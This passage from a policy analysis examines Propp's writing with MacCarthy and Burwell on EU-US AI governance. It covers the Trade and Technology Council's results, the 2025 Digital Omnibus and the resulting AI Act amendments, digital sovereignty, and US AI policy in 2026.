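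A common standard would help much more. If European and American standards bodies adopted the same method for testing a ranking tool for bias, and the Commission listed it as a harmonised standard, the company could run one set of tests, show the results to customers on both continents, and rely on them for a presumption of compliance in Europe. It would still have its other duties under the Act, and a customer in New York City would still need an independent bias audit under local law.

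Mutual recognition would change almost nothing, because the company can assess its own hiring tool anyway. A self-certification scheme might help more. The company would have to meet the same requirements, but it could answer to an agency in Washington instead of authorities in each EU country where it had customers. That could be a real saving for a small firm without European lawyers. It would also be a big concession for the Portuguese authorities, who would have to leave the protection of Portuguese job applicants partly to a foreign regulator.

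### Results against proposals

The TTC produced no self-certification scheme for AI. It could hardly have done so, since MacCarthy and Propp wanted the scheme to come after the EU had fixed its criteria for high-risk systems, and the AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024, four months after the last TTC meeting.

The TTC made progress on mutual recognition, but in fields other than AI. USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) reports that the two sides extended their agreement on pharmaceutical manufacturing to veterinary medicines and updated another on marine equipment. They also hoped to make conformity assessment easier for machinery. A deal on machinery might eventually have covered some AI, because the AI Act applies to AI safety components in machines, but the 2024 statement still mentions only "exploring" cooperation on conformity assessment.

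Joint research came closest to what MacCarthy and Propp had suggested. On January 27, 2023, the Commission and the US government signed an arrangement to cooperate on AI research in extreme weather and climate, emergency response, health, the electricity grid and agriculture. They planned to start with an internal catalogue of useful research. By the Leuven meeting, joint working groups had got as far as defining milestones in several areas. The groups consisted of US science agencies and Commission departments, whereas MacCarthy and Propp had wanted companies involved as well. How much credit the TTC deserves is also debatable, since Burwell and Propp pointed out that the older Science and Technology Agreement, not the TTC, governed transatlantic research cooperation.

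The dialogue agreed at Leuven resembles MacCarthy and Propp's proposal for talks between regulators, but only one of the two participants was a regulator. The AI Office would have enforcement powers, while the AI Safety Institute could test a model but not order a company to change it. MacCarthy and Propp had in mind agencies that handle loans, consumer complaints and jobs. The TTC's Trade and Labor Dialogue brought together governments, unions and employers, but its session in Luleå concentrated on forced labour and the green transition rather than on hiring software.

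These results were closer to what MacCarthy and Propp forecast in their 2021 article than to what they suggested. They had expected different philosophies and interests to limit any agreement, and the TTC mostly stayed within those limits by avoiding contested legal questions.

### What Propp and others thought of it

Burwell and Propp assessed the TTC in October 2022, after two meetings and before the roadmap. They called its policy results "modest" but thought it had created a useful forum, especially for sanctions and export controls after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They were hopeful about its work on AI. They argued that if the EU wanted to sort AI by risk, governments needed common definitions, or at least common ways of determining the level of risk, and that the TTC's efforts were "a positive step in this direction". The vocabulary that followed did not meet that need, because it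 never defined risk.

Burwell and Propp's hopes for the TTC had also shifted since Propp's 2021 article with MacCarthy. In the chapter on its future, they gave more attention to international standards bodies, where they thought both sides had "faltered" and left room for China. They did not discuss self-certification or mutual recognition for AI. They wanted the EU to keep its own standards process open and to seek alignment with American and international standards. They also wanted the TTC to discuss European restrictions on foreign cloud companies and to design arrangements that other democracies could join. They thought the OECD's AI principles might serve as a starting point for wider negotiations, and raised the possibility of a new institution for digital rules that could settle disputes, as the world trading system does for goods. This plan was much larger than anything in the 2021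 article and harder to carry out.

Two years later the Atlantic Council published *Transatlantic horizons* (Fried, Fleck and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays for the next US administration and Commission. One essay recommends "a revamped TTC or similar mechanism" and more cooperation on AI standards, and argues that talks about implementing the AI Act will determine how compatible the two systems are in practice. This essay should not be attributed to Propp. The summary of recommendations does not name its author, but its place in the order of authors suggests that Burwell wrote it. Propp's own essay is about police access to electronic evidence across borders, and recommends finishing an agreement on that subject before the change of leadership on both sides. Erik Brattberg, who wrote on trade in the collection, wanted to keep the TTC but slim it down, with one ministerial meeting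 a year and a small secretariat. He cited its work on AI risk management as a good example of coordination in the face of China.

Other supporters valued the TTC for being practical. Omaar, in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, welcomed the roadmap as a workable path to cooperation. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, welcomed the Leuven commitments on AI. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered the TTC an important platform and the December 2022 meeting pivotal, but thought the TTC's non-binding nature limited its impact.

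*The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that officials might settle the meaning of important words before elected legislators could. If the TTC defined "bias" too narrowly, the definition might leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. The experts' decision to postpone terms under legislative debate addressed much of this concern, but they did not postpone "bias" or "discrimination".

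Americans who disliked the AI Act had the opposite worry, that European rules would enter the United States through joint documents Congress had never voted on. The word lists partly support this worry, since several definitions come from the GDPR or the AI Act. But a definition creates no duty by itself, and other entries come from NIST or American researchers. Both fears overestimated the TTC's influence on legislators. Congress passed no general AI law in those years, and when the EU's legislators revised the Act's definition of an AI system, they took most of the wording from the OECD.

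## How Propp reads the changes in Brussels and Washington since 2025

By the end of 2025 both governments had changed direction. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and the European Commission wanted to postpone the most demanding part of the AI Act. On November 19 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in two bills, one to amend the AI Act and the other the GDPR and related data laws. MacCarthy and Propp examined both bills in Lawfare four weeks later.

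### Why they thought the proposal modest

The main change was to delay the duties for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, such as software used in education, the duties would begin six months after the necessary standards were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they would begin 12 months after the standards were ready, and no later than August 2, 2028. MacCarthy and Propp gave the maximum delays as 16 and 24 months. The second figure should be 12, because the Act already set August 2027 as the start date for regulated products.

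They called the AI changes "minor modifications". The requirements for high-risk systems would take effect unchanged, and national authorities could still act against a system that complied with the Act but proved dangerous. They saw nothing that would stop the Act from working as a comprehensive framework.

Two of their statements about the Act are inaccurate. They counted chatbots as high-risk, which would lead a reader to conclude that the delay covered chatbots too. But the disclosure rules for chatbots have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on the same day.

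MacCarthy and Propp also wrote that providers of high-risk systems must conduct a fundamental rights assessment. They were right that a protection of this kind survived, but Article 27 requires certain users, not providers, to conduct the assessment. Providers have a related duty under Article 9 to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights while they develop and maintain the product.

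### What became law

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI bill on May 7, 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026). Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it took effect on July 27. MacCarthy and Propp had expected decisive action during 2026, and for this bill they were right. The data bill is moving more slowly. In October, the member states agreed only on their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

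The table compares the proposal with the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Start of high-risk duties** | After standards are ready, with latest dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed dates: December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| **Systems on the high-risk list that their makers consider low-risk** | No public registration | Registration stays, with less information |
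| **Sensitive personal data used to detect bias** | Allowed for all AI systems where necessary | Allowed for all AI systems, but only where "strictly necessary" |
| **Staff knowledge of AI** | Governments promote it and companies lose their duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a sufficient level |
| **Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content** | Grace period to February 2, 2027 | Grace period to December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
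| **New bans** | None | AI for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| **AI in machinery** | No special treatment | Moves from the AI Act's high-risk rules to machinery law |

Legislators thus reversed or softened several of the Commission's relaxations, but they were more generous to manufacturers. Besides moving machinery, they narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves a product's performance or convenience. The Commission may also waive individual AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection.

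Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the Act's burdens on business, also found the changes small, but was disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called them "more cosmetic than real" and thought that Brussels had mostly gained time.

The text of the Act's high-risk requirements is nearly unchanged, but the 16-month delay matters more than either account suggests because of a grace period. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements take effect, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The delay extends this exemption to products first sold during those 16 months. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027, for example, could stay in use for years outside the high-risk rules. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day.

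### Competitiveness or American pressure?

MacCarthy and Propp's first main claim is that the package came more from "home-grown fears" about European innovation than from Trump administration pressure. An obvious source of those fears was a 2024 report for the Commission in which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was failing to build an innovative technology industry.

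Their other evidence is that the Commission kept acting against American companies:

- In the week of the proposal, it opened investigations into whether the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft should face the extra duties of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.
- On December 3 it began an antitrust investigation of Meta, which had limited other companies' ability to offer AI services on WhatsApp.
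- On December 5 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.
- On December 8 it opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI.

The Omnibus also left the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act alone, although these were the laws Washington seemed most likely to attack.

Others thought outside pressure played a part. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a pause in parts of the AI Act under pressure from large technology companies and the Trump administration. The enforcement cases show that the Commission was willing to defy Washington over platforms and competition, but it could still have given way on the AI Act.

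The Commission's choice of what to delay is better evidence for MacCarthy and Propp's view. Postponing the rules for general-purpose models would have been an obvious concession to Washington, since they fall heavily on American developers such as OpenAI and Google, but the Commission left them on schedule. Legislators later added special treatment for machinery, which European manufacturers had good reason to want.

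There was also a practical reason for delay, regardless of what anyone in Washington wanted. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). By October 2026, only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, had been published.

Industry pressure is harder to dismiss than pressure from the American government, partly because it also came from Europe. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay four months later. This fits the competitiveness explanation, but it also means "home-grown fears" and corporate lobbying overlapped. American and European companies wanted some of the same relief.

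The overlap is clearer in the data bill. Under the proposal, a company could train AI on personal data by relying on its "legitimate interest", a more flexible legal basis than each person's consent. The GDPR would also not apply to pseudonymised data held by a company with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. MacCarthy and Propp considered this second change minor, since it followed a recent court judgment. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems, whom they quote, called the GDPR proposals "the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years". Large American developers could use the looser rules as easily as a European start-up. In their early 2026 report, Burwell and Propp acknowledged that simplification would probably lighten the burden on large US companies too.

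MacCarthy and Propp are probably right about the main motive, but their evidence is weaker for the claim, made in a heading, that American pressure had "limited impact".

### Did Europe copy the wrong American policy?

Second, they questioned whether the package would work. They wrote that Europe "may be imitating the wrong part" of American support for technology. They saw the important change in Washington as its turn to industrial policy: subsidies, tax credits, faster permits and priority access to energy for data centres. Removing rules, they wrote, was "not the effective part". They doubted that digital regulation was what kept European companies out of the AI market. Crediting the legal scholar Anu Bradford for the argument, they pointed to Europe's fragmented single market, weak capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws.

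The argument is plausible, but they offered little evidence for it. They did not compare companies that received subsidies with companies that gained from deregulation. American companies were also far ahead in cloud computing before the Trump administration adopted either policy, so their current lead cannot show which policy works.

The EU was trying deregulation and investment at the same time, so the contrast between them is also too sharp. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Burwell and Propp mention the plan in their report but caution that it might not attract enough private money. The EU may still have been too timid about investment.

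Propp's joint work with MacCarthy also favors European products more than his joint work with Burwell does. With MacCarthy, he suggested that Europe consider adopting and expanding measures like the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which would set European-content quotas, as high as 70 percent, for critical products. With Burwell, a few weeks later, he warned that buying a costlier and less capable product because it is European "is not the way to grow the economy", and said such choices should be rare. These positions are compatible if "critical products" is a short list, but he doesn't explain in either piece where the list should end. Burwell and Propp were also less certain about why Europe lacked technology giants. They noted that overregulation was the most popular explanation, listed several others and did not choose between them.

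### American hostility and digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty, the aim of depending less on foreign technology, was an old European idea by 2025. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, worries about Chinese network equipment and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had strengthened it. Burwell and Propp argue that Trump's re-election pushed it "into hyperdrive".

Three American companies supplied 65 percent of the EU cloud market in 2021, while European companies supplied less than 16 percent. After the Trump administration briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine during the war in early 2025, Europeans asked whether it could also order American cloud companies to cut off Europe. Microsoft's president publicly promised to fight any such order in court. Burwell and Propp thought such an order unlikely, but they expected fear of this "kill switch" to keep driving demand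 for European alternatives.

The administration's attacks on European laws added to the distrust. The State Department campaigned against the Digital Services Act as censorship, and in December 2025 it barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped design the law. Burwell and Propp defended Europe's right to regulate its own market, but thought the law's lack of definitions left room for abuse.

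As a result, they write, Europeans moved from debating whether to limit foreign technology companies to debating how many limits to set and in which sectors. The debate changed more than the market did. Many of the restrictions were still plans when they wrote, and governments still disagreed about whether a supplier's nationality should matter if it obeyed European law.

The trade deal of July 2025 left most of the dispute unresolved. The joint statement of August 21 did not mention the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, or the taxes that several member states impose on digital services. Four days later, Trump threatened tariffs on countries with such laws and taxes. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen replied in September that Europe sets its own regulations. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers to reconsider some digital rules if they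 wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

The AI Act was rarely the main target in these exchanges. This supports MacCarthy and Propp's argument about the Omnibus, since the Commission amended the AI Act but kept the laws Washington was attacking most.

### The TTC and what might replace it

The TTC seems not to have met since Leuven in April 2024. Even the technical dialogue planned there between the US AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office has become awkward. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

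Burwell and Propp end their report with seven recommendations, and none proposes reviving or replacing the TTC. Three touch on AI:

- **Trusted partners.** Allies should face fewer restrictions than countries such as China. The G7 could be a starting point for compatible digital rules, as it already has AI principles and a code of conduct.
- **Sensitive sectors.** Because AI and other digital tools run through the whole economy, governments should judge particular functions by the consequences of failure and reserve sovereignty requirements for the most serious.
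- **Types of requirement.** Rules on conduct, which might restrict the use of a technology such as AI, are usually better than rules on who owns the supplier.

The remaining four concern competitiveness, calmer rhetoric, legal agreements on data and consistent application across member states. The call for "careful consultations" about new trade barriers is closest to the TTC's old work, but Burwell and Propp do not say who should hold them. In 2022 they imagined a new institution that could settle digital disputes, but by 2026 they were asking mainly for restraint and limited agreements. This was a realistic response to an administration that had paused talks with the EU on access to electronic evidence.

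Antonio Calcara was similarly cautious in a separate Atlantic Council paper, *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026). He judged a grand agreement on AI unfeasible for now and proposed regular policy dialogue and joint assessments of AI security risks. He also gave a reason not to be nostalgic about earlier cooperation. Despite years of TTC meetings, the Biden administration's export rule for AI chips put Poland, Portugal and several other EU members under stricter limits than their neighbours, and European leaders feared it would split the single market.

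### Is Washington still deregulating?

Four days before MacCarthy and Propp's article appeared, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and it put some states' federal broadband money at risk. The order could not cancel a state law, which takes a court or Congress, but it targeted the part of the American system that most resembled Europe's and singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. MacCarthy and Propp did not discuss the order, but it seems to support the contrast between a Europe that legislates and an America that deregulates.

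Events in 2026, after both of Propp's joint pieces, complicate his reading. His own article of June 2026 is about cloud companies. That month, a new executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

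During those weeks, an American developer had more to fear from Washington than from Brussels. The AI Act doesn't require a company to get the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn under Article 93, but the Act sets out the grounds and procedure for doing so, and a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. In early November, the US administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information.

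On September 29 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitment to hire outside auditors goes further than the EU's AI Act, which does not require them for general-purpose models. But it is voluntary, and it does not help a job applicant rejected by a smaller company's software.

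The United States was therefore removing some controls on AI while adding others. It opposed state rules on discrimination and paid close attention to the most powerful models, mostly without new statutes. "Deregulation" is a good description of its opposition to state rules but a poor one of its approach to powerful models. Both policies fit the older contrast in Propp's work between European legislation and American reliance on agencies, orders and company promises.

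Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, argued on September 2 that the gap is smaller than it looks because American courts do some of the policing, according to AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). She has a diplomatic interest in playing down the dispute, but her point is fair. A company that expects a costly lawsuit may test its product as carefully as one that expects an inspection. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed and can afford to sue. Europe's high-risk rules were meant to catch a faulty hiring tool before it rejected anyone, and Europe has postponed them until December 2027.
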